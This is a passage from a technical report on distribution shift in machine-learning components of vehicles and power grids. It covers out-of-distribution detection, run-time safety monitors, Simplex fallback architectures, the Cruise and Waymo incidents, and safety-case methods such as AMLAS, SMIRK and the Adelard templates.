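Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, strengthened the limit by showing that a lack of overlap does not guarantee that detection is learnable, even in a weaker sense that lets the amount of training data needed vary from case to case. Detection is learnable in this weaker sense if a fixed minimum distance separates familiar from unfamiliar inputs, or if the two do not overlap and one of the distributions is smooth, meaning that its probability density has no sudden jumps.

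Assuming a minimum distance between familiar and unfamiliar inputs is plausible when a bicycle appears in place of a car, given a suitable way to measure distance. It is much less plausible when fog thickens gradually. The theorems therefore do not contradict Yang and colleagues' good results, but those results cannot show that the detector would catch every other shift.

The theorems also do not rule out a limit on false alarms, because such a limit depends only on familiar data. Engineers can still use other knowledge. The range check on grid loads, for example, involves no learning about unfamiliar loads.

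### Predicting danger instead of novelty

In another test by Yang and colleagues, lines painted on the road misled a self-driving network at a right turn. The detector flagged all 105 drives, but only 64 ended in a crash. In the other 41, the car took the turn safely despite the unfamiliar lines.

Lin and Lee (2025) argue in *Monitor and Recover* that detecting novelty is the wrong goal because it can cause needless alarms. Such alarms make people stop paying attention, as has happened with medical monitors, and may leave a system without human help unable to act. Lin and Lee propose monitoring safety directly.

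In *Safety Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems in Out-of-Distribution Scenarios*, Lin, Dutta and colleagues (2025) illustrate the difference between unfamiliar and unsafe conditions with a small neural network that balances a pole on a moving cart. They changed the gravity and the pole's length and mass, and ran 100 simulations for each setting. In many settings, the movements were very unlike those in training, but the pole stayed up. The controller handled changes in mass well and stronger gravity less well.

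A cart and pole are much simpler than a car in traffic, and novelty still matters even though the outcomes were safe. Hodge and colleagues point out that an unfamiliar situation may be safe, but a safety case built on familiar conditions cannot guarantee it. Unlike an alarm about a predicted collision, which is a reason to expect harm, a novelty alarm is a reason to doubt that the safety evidence applies.

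Lin and colleagues' monitor uses signal temporal logic, a formal language for requirements on quantities that change over time. Their requirement is that, throughout the next five time steps, the vehicle stays more than a distance c from every obstacle. A robustness value measures how comfortably it meets this requirement:

ρ = smallest value of (distance to an obstacle − c)

The minimum covers all obstacles and all five steps. If c is 0.3 metres and the closest the vehicle will come to any obstacle is 0.42 metres from a wall, ρ is 0.12 metres. A negative ρ means a violation.

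A network predicts the next five states from the last five, and the monitor calculates ρ from the prediction. The monitor allows for overly optimistic predictions by setting a margin with adaptive conformal prediction, which widens the margin after a miss. It raises an alarm if the predicted ρ is smaller than the margin, for example if ρ is 0.12 metres and the margin is 0.15 metres.

The monitor also saves sequences that it predicted badly. The researchers group these and train an additional predictor for each group, and the monitor later selects the predictor that best fits the current movement. This keeps the margin from becoming too wide in the new conditions.

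They tested the monitor in two simulations. In the first, a small car drove round a hallway with a lidar-based controller, and the shift consisted of missing or noisy lidar measurements. In the second, a controller trained on a race track with one other vehicle had to drive among as many as five. The table gives averages over ten trials for the most severe version of each shift.

| Shift | Result | Prediction alone | With margin | With margin and extra predictors |
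|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 of 21 lidar rays missing | Violations caught | 48% | 56% | 94% |
| | Precision | 100% | 92% | 76% |
| Noisy lidar | Violations caught | 79% | 96% | 98% |
| | Precision | 97% | 61% | 79% |
| Up to five other vehicles | Violations caught | 82% | 97% | 98% |
| | Precision | 71% | 54% | 59% |

With the margin and extra predictors, the alarms came an average of 4.8 to 4.9 steps before the violation, out of a possible 5. These precision figures are far higher than those in the base-rate table, but dangerous moments were probably also far more common than in ordinary driving.

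The last column also describes a monitor that has already trained on data from the new conditions. The column before it applies when a shift first occurs, and it shows that the monitor fails to detect 44% of violations with five rays missing.

### What the safety monitor assumes about shift

The conformal guarantee is only an average over time. With the researchers' settings, the share of the first T steps in which the margin is wide enough is at least

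0.9 − 21 / T

The figure is 79.5% after 200 steps, the length of the longest hallway drives. In the experiments, performance dropped suddenly at difficult places such as sharp corners.

A robust margin would offer more than an average, but a 90% guarantee requires a total variation distance below 0.1, and the shifts here were too large. Lin and colleagues estimated distances of 0.17 to 0.45 in the shifted conditions and 0.14 to 0.16 even in the supposedly familiar ones.

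The monitor's most restrictive assumption is that its data on the map, the vehicle's state and every obstacle contain no errors. In the hallway, the missing lidar rays caused the controller to make errors, but the monitor still received the car's exact position. On a real road, fog might hide a pedestrian from both. The predicted path would then look safe because the pedestrian would be missing from the list of obstacles.

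The monitor can therefore handle unfamiliar movement, but not unfamiliar images that cause the perception system to miss objects. If it replaced a novelty detector, nothing would check perception. Using both would catch more failures but cause more false alarms. Engineers also have to specify the right safety property, since a vehicle can drive into an empty construction zone without breaking a rule about distance to obstacles.

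### What to show before relying on a detector

Hodge and colleagues advise engineers to state measurable requirements, such as a maximum false alarm rate at a given detection rate, instead of asking for a "robust" detector. These numbers should be based on the system's hazards, because a detector that works 99% of the time may still be inadequate if the remaining 1% includes the situations most likely to injure someone. Missing an unfamiliar input is usually worse than raising a false alarm, but frequent false alarms slow the system down and make operators distrust it.

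A detector's test data need as much scrutiny as its score, because a photograph of a cat among road signs is much easier to detect than an unfamiliar sign that resembles a familiar one. Hodge and colleagues describe the harder case as an open challenge. Making a detector more sensitive to such small differences can also make it react to harmless noise. Large pretrained models are also harder to test, because their training data may already include the supposedly unfamiliar images.

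Engineers must also show that the detector responds to features that matter for the task. Hodge and colleagues give the example of a robot that learned to avoid collisions in buildings with white ceilings. A black ceiling is unfamiliar, but it should not stop the robot, because ceiling colour is irrelevant to avoiding obstacles.

Detectors need separate evidence about timing, but few studies report how long their detectors take, and fewer still give the worst case. Yang and colleagues report an average of 19 milliseconds, but an engineer would also need to know how often a frame takes longer than the 50 milliseconds available. Detectors must also react to changes on different timescales, from a lamp failing in a warehouse to crops growing around a farm robot.

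A detector can share the weaknesses of the component it monitors. A detector built into the same network is efficient, but a fault in that network can affect both the detector and the component. A separate detector is more independent, though it may still use the same camera and training data. Hodge and colleagues cite a comparison of 20 methods in which incorrect training labels clearly reduced detection performance, and many methods could no longer separate misclassified familiar images from unfamiliar ones.

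## Fallback and recovery after an alarm

An alarm makes a machine safer only if the machine responds by doing something safer. A fallback is the simpler or more cautious behaviour it switches to, and it often has to work while another part of the system is failing.

### The Simplex architecture

Engineers use the term run-time assurance for designs that check a controller during operation and override it when necessary. One widely used design, the Simplex architecture, pairs a learned controller with a simpler backup controller that engineers can verify. *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022) compares it to a driving instructor's car, which has a second steering wheel and a second set of brakes. Many times a second, the software goes through these steps:

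1. It reads the machine's estimated state, such as its position and speed, and the action that the learned controller proposes.
2. It predicts the state that this action would lead to by the next check.
3. It works out whether the backup controller could keep the machine safe from that state.
4. If so, it lets the action through. If not, the backup takes over.

A barrier-based filter, by contrast, makes the smallest correction it can and leaves the learned controller in charge.

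The safety proof covers only the backup and the switching rule, so the learned controller can be as complex as its designers like. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote et al., 2021) points out that engineers don't have to repeat the proof when they change the learned controller. The proof is useful under distribution shift because it allows for any action the learned controller might propose on an unfamiliar input. Like a barrier-based filter's guarantee, it still requires an accurate model and state estimate.

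The same design can protect a machine when its human operator fails. In May 2016 a student F-16 pilot lost consciousness in a tight turn, and the aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. The pilot did not respond to spoken warnings in the cockpit or the instructor's radio calls. The aircraft's collision avoidance system then levelled the wings and pulled up, less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

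### Switching while the backup can still work

The system has to switch to the backup while the backup can still keep it safe. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car traveling at 100 miles per hour, two feet from a wall. The car has not yet broken the rule against hitting the wall, but braking can no longer prevent the crash.

Let A be the set of states that obey the safety rule, and let φ(t; x) be the state after t seconds of backup control, starting from x. The safe set is then

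S = {x : φ(t; x) is in A for every t ≥ 0}

Software can simulate the backup for a limited time, perhaps a few seconds, and check that the machine obeys the rule throughout and ends in a state it can hold indefinitely, such as standing still in a safe place. A longer simulation gives the backup more time to recover, but small errors in the starting state may grow as it runs.

For a car approaching a stationary obstacle, the backup might be full braking at b metres per second squared. If the next check comes after τ seconds and the learned controller could accelerate at up to a in the meantime, the backup must take over now unless the distance d satisfies

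d ≥ vτ + aτ²/2 + (v + aτ)² / (2b)

The first two terms give the distance the car covers before the next check, and the last gives the distance it needs to stop from the speed it has reached by then. At 20 metres per second, with b = 7, a = 3 and a check every 0.1 seconds, the backup has to take over about 31 metres away. If the software also needs 0.3 seconds of camera images before it can raise an alarm, the distance rises to about 40 metres. An accurate alarm at 25 metres would come too late for braking to prevent a collision.

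Engineers can usually verify only part of the true safe set, so the backup sometimes takes over unnecessarily. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2026) reduces this problem for mobile robots by calculating the safe region for the current context and choosing among several backups. The system stayed safe under injected faults and shielded a controller trained by imitation. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) replaces the advance proof that the backup is safe with checks during operation, so even a neural network can serve as the backup.

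Designers also have to decide when the learned controller may take over again. Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019) note in *Neural Simplex Architecture* that in the traditional Simplex design it never does. Their version hands control back and retrains the learned controller during operation to make it safer. Some other systems hand control back as soon as the machine returns to the safe set. This may be too early after a distribution shift. For example, a car that has slowed down in fog is in a safer state, but its camera images still differ from the training data as much as before.

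### Fallbacks for cars, aircraft and grids

A car can stop, but the place where it stops matters. Cruise, General Motors' driverless taxi subsidiary, ranked its fallbacks by how much driving ability the car had left. Cruise (2024) published the scheme in a technical analysis by the engineering firm Exponent:

| State | Problem | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Harmless malfunction | Carry on until the end of the shift |
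| 2 | Tolerable malfunction in a safety system | Finish the trip, under tighter limits if needed, and return for repair |
| 3 | Malfunction that may affect driving | Pull over at a safe place |
| 4 | Partial loss of the main driving system | Slow gradually to a stop, steering away from places such as intersections |
| 5 | Total loss of the main driving system | Stop quickly in the lane |

A car that has lost more of its driving ability performs a simpler manoeuvre, which may leave it in a worse place. Stopping in the lane requires very little perception, but other vehicles may hit the car or be unable to get past. Pulling over clears the lane but requires the car to detect what is around it. The scheme also depends on detecting a malfunction, so a perception network that misreads an unfamiliar scene may not trigger any of these states.

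A fixed-wing aircraft has to keep flying, so its fallback might be to circle in clear airspace. If a runway-finding network raises an alarm during landing, the crew can climb away and try again. Climbing gives them height and time but uses fuel, and they still have to land somewhere.

A power grid cannot simply stop after an alarm. When a load forecast becomes unreliable, operators can add extra reserve and make manual corrections. A conventional solver can take over when a learned power-flow prediction fails its check.

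Under the practical standard in the Delft experiments, the solver would have to handle at least 78% of cases with changed layouts and the usual loads, and every case with the most altered layouts and changed loads. Liu and colleagues also define a strict standard, which limits the typical power mismatch to a tenth of the typical load. An operator who used it would send more cases to the solver. Because a shift can make most predictions fail at once, the control room needs enough conventional computing capacity for the whole workload.

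### The Cruise crash of October 2023

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a human-driven Nissan hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise taxi in the next lane. The taxi hit her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres) while trying to pull over.

According to Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* (2023), the taxi's software chose how to respond to a collision based on the type of road user involved, the point of impact and the apparent severity. The taxi would often pull over, but in some cases it would stay where it was. In the collision that prompted the recall, the software mistook a frontal impact for a side impact, so it chose to pull over instead of making an emergency stop.

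Exponent traced the mistake to object tracking. The software located the impact from the positions it had recorded for nearby objects just before the collision. The pedestrian was so low and close to the car that the lidar sensors could detect only her raised leg, which pointed towards the next lane, so the software placed her beside the car. It also treated every unclassified object as a pedestrian, which is a sensible precaution against misclassification but did not correct the wrong location.

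A map error also contributed. The taxi was already in the outermost lane, where the pull-over should have ended, but the map mislabeled the lane's edge. The software therefore did not accept the taxi's position as a stopping place.

| Seconds after impact | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 | The taxi hits the pedestrian at 18.6 mph (30 km/h) |
| 1.78 | It comes to a stop |
| 1.83 | It starts moving again to pull over |
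| 3.8 | A wheel slips because the pedestrian's body resists the movement |
| 5.8 | A mismatch between wheel speeds triggers a degraded state and a stop |
| 8.8 | The taxi comes to rest, after reaching up to 7.7 mph (12 km/h) |

The collision alarm had worked, but the fallback relied on the same tracking that had lost the pedestrian. A wheel-speed check stopped the taxi because it did not depend on the cameras, the lidar or the map. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) notes that the taxi might otherwise have dragged her up to 100 feet. However, the check took effect only after four seconds of movement, and it detected a problem with the car's motion, not a person underneath.

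Giving a fallback a different algorithm or sensor can make it less dependent on failed perception. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) applies the Simplex idea to perception for this reason. Different sensors can still share a blind spot, such as the area under a car, which is hard for most of them to cover.

Koopman argues that the taxi should have waited briefly for remote staff before moving again. They connected within five seconds of the impact, but the taxi had set off about three seconds earlier. He suggests that criticism of earlier robotaxis for blocking traffic may have encouraged Cruise to make its cars move out of the way quickly. In this case, blocking the lane for a few more seconds would have done little harm.

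The crash does not show that a learned component failed because of distribution shift. The circumstances were so rare that Cruise spent about three weeks searching its driving data and running simulations, so its engineers had probably tested few cases like it. But Exponent attributes the pull-over to the hidden view and the map error, and either could mislead software with no learned component. Cruise recalled 950 driving systems and developed an update that, it reported, would have kept the taxi where it was.

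### The San Francisco power cut of December 2025

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's vehicles treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes request confirmation from remote staff and wait for the answer before proceeding. The vehicles crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025).

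Waymo (2026) gave California's Public Utilities Commission a more detailed account. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 of its vehicles operated in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes that met the commission's definition of a stoppage. Some of these stops had other causes, such as congestion. The vehicles had no notable trouble for the first few hours, but from about 5 p.m. requests for confirmation far exceeded the usual number and remote staff fell behind. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m. The vehicle drove on by itself after more than 96% of the stops, and people had to retrieve it after the rest.

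In *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), city agencies identified 42 reported incidents involving automated vehicles between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. Most reports came between 6 and 8 p.m., after Waymo had suspended its service. One stalled vehicle delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes, and others got in the way of fire crews and public transport. The agencies could not fully separate these effects from those of the power cut, and they believe their records omit many incidents.

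It is reasonably cautious for a single vehicle to wait for confirmation at a dark signal, but the trouble came from many vehicles doing so at the same time. In an invented example, a fleet of 800 vehicles has 20 remote workers, who can together answer 40 requests a minute. Normally each vehicle asks for help once every two hours, so about 7 requests arrive per minute. In a blackout each vehicle needs help after every 10 minutes of driving. The queue then grows until about 400 vehicles are stopped at any moment, each waiting an average of 10 minutes.

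At a city hearing in March 2026, Waymo would not disclose its ratio of remote staff to vehicles, according to SFCTA, the county transportation authority. The waiting vehicles also made conditions worse for the rest of the fleet. Some robotaxis were blocking others, so staff might have had to move them in a particular order, according to a commentary from Stanford CIS, a research centre at Stanford's law school.

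Philip Koopman told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" and not a software failure in the cars. The distinction matters for safety analysis because even if engineers show that one vehicle rarely needs help, they can't multiply that small probability by the size of the fleet to estimate how many will need help at once. The vehicles run similar software and encounter the same shift, so their requests arrive at the same time.

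Waymo has since added an alert for sudden surges in requests and a way to mark an area as blacked out. At the March hearing, a Waymo manager said vehicles in such an area would no longer need to ask for help at dark signals (ABC7 News, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*, 2026). Marking an area this way reduces the queue but removes a human check, and it covers only one cause of mass requests. On 4 July 2026, more than 30 Waymo vehicles got stuck in a parking area for the city's fireworks show, and others later blocked traffic lanes (KQED, *San Francisco Mayor Daniel Lurie Calls on State to Tighten Autonomous Vehicle*, 2026).

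The Cruise taxi moved before remote staff could help, while many Waymo vehicles waited too long for a response. Koopman's advice to wait briefly therefore works only if enough staff are available. A vehicle also needs a safe action to take if nobody answers within a set time.

### Recovery instead of abstention

In many systems, the learned component abstains on unfamiliar inputs, leaving the decision to a fallback or a person. Lin and Lee instead propose "monitor and recover", which combines safety monitoring with a recovery step that modifies the incoming data so that the component can keep working.

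Their recovery example is for image classifiers. The software uses the Wasserstein distance to compare a set of new images with a validation set from familiar conditions. An agent trained by reinforcement learning then chooses a transformation that should leave the content of the images unchanged, such as removing noise or spreading out the brightness values. After the software applies it, the agent chooses the next one. The agent's rewards are based on how close the images have come to the validation set. The method does not retrain the classifier or use its outputs to choose the transformations.

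The order of the transformations can matter. In a foggy image, all the brightness values might lie between 140 and 200 on a scale from 0 to 255. Stretching them over the whole scale makes both the outline of a car and the noise about four times stronger, so removing noise first may work better.

In tests with weather changes and image corruptions, the method recovered part of the performance that the classifiers had lost. The tests did not involve a moving vehicle, where the transformations would also have to be fast enough. No transformation can restore a car that glare has erased from the image. The method also does not help with concept shift, where the image may already be clear.

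Recovery could also hide a problem. A transformation might make images look more like the training data while blurring out a distant pedestrian. A novelty detector that received only the modified images might then stop raising alarms. It would be safer to run the detector on the original images as well, and to slow the car while it relies on modified ones.

### Handing over to a person

A person who takes over is also a backup controller, so the handover has to come while that person still has enough time, attention and information to prevent harm.

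Exponent's analysis uses typical response times of 2 to 3 seconds for drivers who meet an unexpected hazard at night, and 1.1 to 1.6 seconds for an expected one. At 20 metres per second, a delay of 2 to 3 seconds adds 40 to 60 metres to the stopping distance of about 29 metres in the braking example. The driver would therefore need an alert 69 to 89 metres from the obstacle, whereas automatic braking could start as late as about 31 metres away. Human takeover is much more practical for grid operators because they often have hours to respond to a bad forecast.

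Those response times don't apply to a driver who has stopped paying attention. The NTSB investigated a crash in Philadelphia in which the driver of a Ford with partial automation failed to respond to stopped vehicles ahead. Investigators found that substance use, speeding and disengagement from driving may have interacted, and that phone use and overreliance on the automation likely caused the disengagement. The crash shows why designers can't assume that a driver is ready to take over, although it doesn't establish how much the automation contributed. Frequent false alarms make drivers even less likely to be ready.

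The person also needs to know what has happened. Cruise's remote staff could see and hear that the taxi had hit a pedestrian, which its software had not recognized. But the first video they received covered only three seconds around the collision, and Cruise's incident team initially classed the crash as minor. Koopman found that what the remote staff knew about the dragging did not reach the company's crisis team until early the next morning.

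Emergency calls during the San Francisco power cut are a rare measurement of remote assistance under heavy demand. Between about 3 and 8 p.m., the city's emergency dispatchers made 31 calls to Waymo's hotline for first responders. The calls averaged five minutes, though one lasted 53 minutes, and the dispatchers spent most of the total 2 hours and 36 minutes on hold.

These figures cover a telephone line for emergency services, and remote staff may have answered the vehicles' own requests faster or slower. Dispatchers also faced delays outside the power cut. According to SFMTA, they made five calls totalling 38 minutes on 8 June 2025 without an effective response. A company that relies on remote help therefore needs to test its response times under many simultaneous requests from vehicles and callers, because times from an ordinary day will probably be too optimistic.

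## Building a safety case for a learned component

A safety case sets out how evidence such as detector error rates, braking distances and the response times of remote staff supports the conclusion that a vehicle is safe enough to use. None of these measurements is enough by itself to show that. For a learned component, the case must also explain why results from test data should apply in operation, and distribution shift can undermine that explanation at several points.

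### Claims, evidence and defeaters

A safety case starts from a claim, a statement that could be true or false. Engineers break this claim into smaller ones until they can support each directly with evidence, such as test results. The argument is the reasoning that connects the evidence to the claims, and the context states the conditions under which the claims should hold.

A defeater is a reason the argument might fail. *Defeater Cards* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a claim that a small drone can fly safely in the current wind. A possible defeater is unexpected wind shear or turbulence at higher altitudes.

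Engineers usually draw the argument as a diagram. A small one for a stop-sign detector might look like this:

```
CLAIM: The detector finds stop signs reliably enough for the car to stop
|  CONTEXT: British roads, by day and night, in rain and fog
|  ASSUMPTION: The brakes work as specified
|
+-- CLAIM: The detector meets its requirements on the test images
|      EVIDENCE: Test results
|
+-- CLAIM: The test images represent the roads where the car will drive
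       EVIDENCE: Comparison of the images with road and weather records
       DEFEATER: The car has a newer camera than the one used for the images
```

The two lower claims support the top one but do not prove it. For example, the few signs the detector misses might all be on fast roads, where a miss is most dangerous.

Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) distinguish rebutting from undercutting defeaters in a set of argument templates for the British safety consultancy Adelard. A rebutting defeater is a reason to believe the claim is false, such as a record of cars driving past stop signs. An undercutting defeater is only a reason to doubt the claim, such as a switch to a newer camera. Distribution shift usually starts as an undercutting defeater, because the stop-sign detector may work perfectly well with the new camera, but the old test results no longer show that it does.

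### AMLAS, from scoping to deployment

AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems) is the University of York's method for building a safety case for a learned component. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) sets out six stages, each with an argument template for engineers to fill in. Engineers who find a problem at one stage may have to return to an earlier one. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) works through the stages for a stop-sign detector.

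In the scoping stage, the claim is that, in a stated environment, the component meets the safety requirements assigned to it. The evidence includes descriptions of the system and its surroundings, and the argument relies on the engineers' hazard analysis having produced the right requirements. In the example, the detector must correctly locate a stop sign in 95% of frames where one is within 80 metres. False detections must occur in fewer than 1% of frames, and position estimates must be accurate to within 1.2 metres.

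The engineers derive such numbers from how many missed signs they will accept per 1,000 miles and how many signs they expect a car to pass. If they accept one missed sign per 1,000 miles and expect 200 signs over that distance, the car can miss at most 1 sign in 200. In a town with 1,000 signs per 1,000 miles, the same miss rate gives five missed signs, so the requirement itself is too weak there.

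The second stage translates the safety requirements into requirements for the model. Engineers use expert reviews or simulations to support the claim that the translation preserves the intent of the safety requirements. Paterson and colleagues require a mean average precision of at least 0.90, a score that combines missed signs, false detections and how well the predicted boxes fit. The engineers must also show that a model with this score would satisfy the original three requirements. The model must reach this score across stated levels of rain, fog, glare, ambient light, obstruction and damage to the sign. Falling snow is not on the list, so the safety argument could fail in a snowy winter even if the model met every requirement.

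For data management, the claim is that the data are relevant, complete, accurate and balanced enough to develop and test the model. The evidence is the record of how engineers collected, labelled and checked the images. In the example, the images came from Germany and from a different camera, so the engineers had to remove signs that don't apply on British roads and show that the two cameras were comparable. They also added synthetic images of heavy rain because they had too few real ones. A shift could defeat the claim if real rain looks different from synthetic rain, or if British roadsides differ from German ones in ways that affect the detector.

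Balancing the training data can itself cause distribution shift. The example calls for equal numbers of images of each road sign, which helps the model learn rare signs. But some signs are far more common than others on the road, so balancing the data deliberately introduces label shift, and the model's confidence scores may need correcting before the car relies on them.

In the model learning stage, engineers claim that they developed the model appropriately and that it meets its requirements on an internal test set. They log their decisions as evidence. One decision in the example is to start from a network trained for an autonomous truck, on the grounds that the driving scenes are similar. A truck's camera is typically mounted higher than a car's, so that reasoning could fail for nearby signs.

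Verification tests the finished model on data not used in its development. Test results and, for some properties, mathematical proofs support the claim that the model still meets its requirements. The engineers include difficult images, such as partly hidden signs in fog and low light. In an illustrative result, the score drops below 0.90 when simulated fog exceeds a level of 0.5. This result supports the claim only if real fog on the car's routes stays below the equivalent level and affects images in much the same way as the simulated fog.

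The deployment claim is that the component continues to meet its requirements once it is installed in the car. The car's computer may need a compressed version of the network with less precise weights, so the engineers repeat the tests on that hardware. They also record their assumptions about the inputs the model will receive and plan how to monitor those inputs. If the inputs change and no monitor detects it, the test results may no longer apply, but the written case will not show this.

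AMLAS was designed mainly for models that learn from labelled examples. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (2025) adapts its stages to controllers that learn by trial and error, and illustrates them with a vehicle that must reach a goal without hitting an obstacle.

### SMIRK, a complete case in a simulator

A Swedish project of companies and researchers used AMLAS to build a safety case for SMIRK, a pedestrian emergency-braking system. The project made the software, data and argument public in 2022. SMIRK exists only in a simulator, and its developers warn against using it in a real vehicle.

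Its operational design domain (ODD) is deliberately narrow. The car drives at up to 70 km/h on a straight rural road, in clear daylight, with no other traffic and at most one pedestrian, who moves in a straight line at a constant speed.

When the radar detects an object that the car would hit within four seconds, a neural network checks the camera image for a pedestrian. If it finds one, the car brakes only if the detection passes an out-of-distribution (OOD) check and a few hand-written rules. The developers identified two hazards: failing to brake for a pedestrian, and "ghost braking" for something else. They judged that the driver could brake if the system missed a pedestrian, but could not compensate for sudden ghost braking.

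The simulator had eight pedestrian figures, and the team recorded each in 616 scenarios with different speeds, angles and distances. They also recorded five simple shapes, such as cones and spheres, as unfamiliar objects. They developed the detector on three figures and one shape and kept the others for testing. The final verification set had 208,884 images of a businesswoman, a child, a construction worker, cubes and pyramids. Engineers who had not developed the model ran these tests.

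The table compares the published requirements with the results. The verification results in the first two rows are for the child figure, on which the detector performed worst.

| Requirement | Limit | Internal test | Verification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians correctly detected within 80 m | At least 93% | 95.9% | 99.4% |
| Pedestrians missed within 50 m | At most 7% | 0.31% | 0.81% |
| False detections per image, without OOD check | At most 0.1% | 0.42% | 0.21% |
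| False detections per image, with OOD check | At most 0.1% | 0.012% | 0.015% |
| Sequences of five images with more than one miss | At most 1% | 0.24% | 2.3% |
| Largest position error | 50 cm | 12.7 cm | 12.8 cm |

The detector needed the out-of-distribution (OOD) check to meet the limit on false detections. The check, which uses an autoencoder, rejected all the simple shapes in these tests. It was unreliable at close range, so the developers switched it off for objects less than 10 metres away.

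The result for sequences of images does not meet the published requirement, which allows more than one miss in at most 1% of sequences. In verification, 2.3% of sequences had more than one miss. The developers used a limit of 3% when they reported the internal test, and they counted the requirement as met in both the internal test and verification. One of the two limits may be a misprint, but a safety case should make clear which one applies.

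In the driving tests, SMIRK started braking at the first opportunity in all 25 pedestrian scenarios and avoided a collision in 23. In the other two, the pedestrian started 15 or 20 metres from the car, too close for it to stop. SMIRK never braked for the simple shapes.

The OOD check protects against ghost braking but could increase the risk of not braking for a real pedestrian. If the check rejects an object even once, SMIRK ignores that object from then on and leaves the braking to the driver. A pedestrian in an unusual costume might get no automatic braking even if the detector had found them. The check examines only the area around the detected object. An earlier version examined the whole image and was promising at detecting nightfall or heavy fog, but it could not reliably pick out the shapes.

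The developers conclude that their evidence is sufficient within the narrow ODD, but they have not analysed how the argument would transfer to a real car. The simulated roads contain only what the team put there, so the detector had little chance to mistake a tree or a signpost for a person. Every pedestrian had the same radar signature. The safety case also omits how SMIRK would interact with a car's other driver-assistance systems.

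Other teams have since applied AMLAS to systems outside the car industry. Paterson and colleagues describe a full public case for a wildfire alert system, organised around the hazards of missing a real fire and reporting a false one. For automated vehicles, *The Open Autonomy Safety Case Framework* (Wagner and Carlan, 2024) presents the first nine levels of an argument template designed to comply with the UL 4600 standard. The template is much broader than SMIRK's case and covers the company's safety culture as well as the vehicle, but it contains no test results.

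### Adelard's templates for monitors and change

AMLAS organises the argument around the steps of developing a model. The Adelard templates, written for Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, begin with the whole system. Their top claim is that the system is acceptably safe. Bloomfield and colleagues split this into the claims that the system meets its requirements at deployment and that it will continue to meet them. Change over time is therefore one of the two main branches of the argument, whereas AMLAS covers it mostly under deployment.

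A separate template covers a learned sensor with three kinds of monitor, called guards. An environment guard checks for unfamiliar conditions. A health guard checks the model itself, for example by testing whether small changes to an image change the model's answer. A behaviour guard checks that outputs and actions stay within permitted limits, such as a lower top speed in bad weather.

Each guard has gaps, so the engineers have to argue that the guards work together. A model can give a stable answer to an unfamiliar image, so a health guard cannot replace an environment guard. Bloomfield and colleagues keep machine learning out of the guards in their example because the argument requires more confidence in the guards than in the sensor.

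They list defeaters (objections to the safety case) for the guards and possible remedies. A guard might be too slow, its confidence measure might be unproven, or it might intervene so often that it makes the rest of the system unsafe. Many of these objections came from two workshops with outside experts.

If five independent sensors are each right 90% of the time, a majority of them is right 99.1% of the time. But if all five use models trained on data without a certain object, they may all miss it, and the majority vote doesn't help. This possibility is a defeater for the 99.1% figure, so the safety case needs separate evidence that the sensors' errors are independent.

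The Adelard templates are less prescriptive than AMLAS and had not been applied to a specific vehicle when they were published. A team could reasonably use AMLAS to generate the evidence and the Adelard defeaters to challenge it.

### From a test set to the operational design domain

The weakest step in most of these arguments is the one from good test results to safe performance throughout the ODD. In AMLAS, this step rests on a claim that the test data are sufficient for the operating context, which engineers justify in writing. Paterson and colleagues acknowledge that complete coverage is unlikely for most real systems. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (2024), a survey, calls validation of the complete ODD impossible because the inputs have so many dimensions.

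A data coverage argument divides the ODD into combinations of conditions and shows that the test set includes enough examples of each. The stop-sign example has four levels each of rain, fog and glare, and three each of ambient light, obstruction and damage. This gives 4³ × 3³ = 1,728 combinations, although some may not occur in practice.

To be 95% confident that a detector finds at least 95% of signs in one combination, engineers need 59 independent images without a miss. For all 1,728 combinations, they need about 102,000 images. They would need many more if the images were successive frames from the same drives, or if the detector made any mistakes.

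Such an argument can protect against one important kind of shift. If e_c is the miss rate in combination c and q_c is the share of signs the car meets in that combination, the overall miss rate is

Σ q_c · e_c ≤ largest e_c

If the miss rate is at most 5% in every combination of conditions, it is at most 5% overall, however often each combination occurs. A car could then move from a dry region to a foggy one and its overall miss rate would stay within 5%, which an average over the whole test set would not guarantee.

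The bound still assumes that the images in each combination resemble those the car will meet there. A new camera, or a type of fog that scatters light differently, could raise the miss rate within a combination. Covering the inputs also does not protect against concept shift, such as that caused by rooftop solar panels for a load forecaster.

A dataset can also contain many images but little variety. SMIRK's verification set had more than 200,000 images but only three pedestrian figures. If these were a random sample of people, success with all three would show with 95% confidence only that the detector works for at least 37% of people (0.05 to the power of 1/3). This matters much less in SMIRK's own ODD, because the simulator has only eight figures and the team used them all, but pedestrians on a real country road are not limited to a fixed set.

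The driving tests also covered only some combinations of conditions. SMIRK's developers chose 25 of 2,430 scenarios so that every pair of conditions appeared at least once. This efficiently finds failures that depend on one or two conditions, but it can miss those that depend on three or more, such as a failure that occurs only when a child runs diagonally towards a fast car.

### Confirmation bias and the search for defeaters

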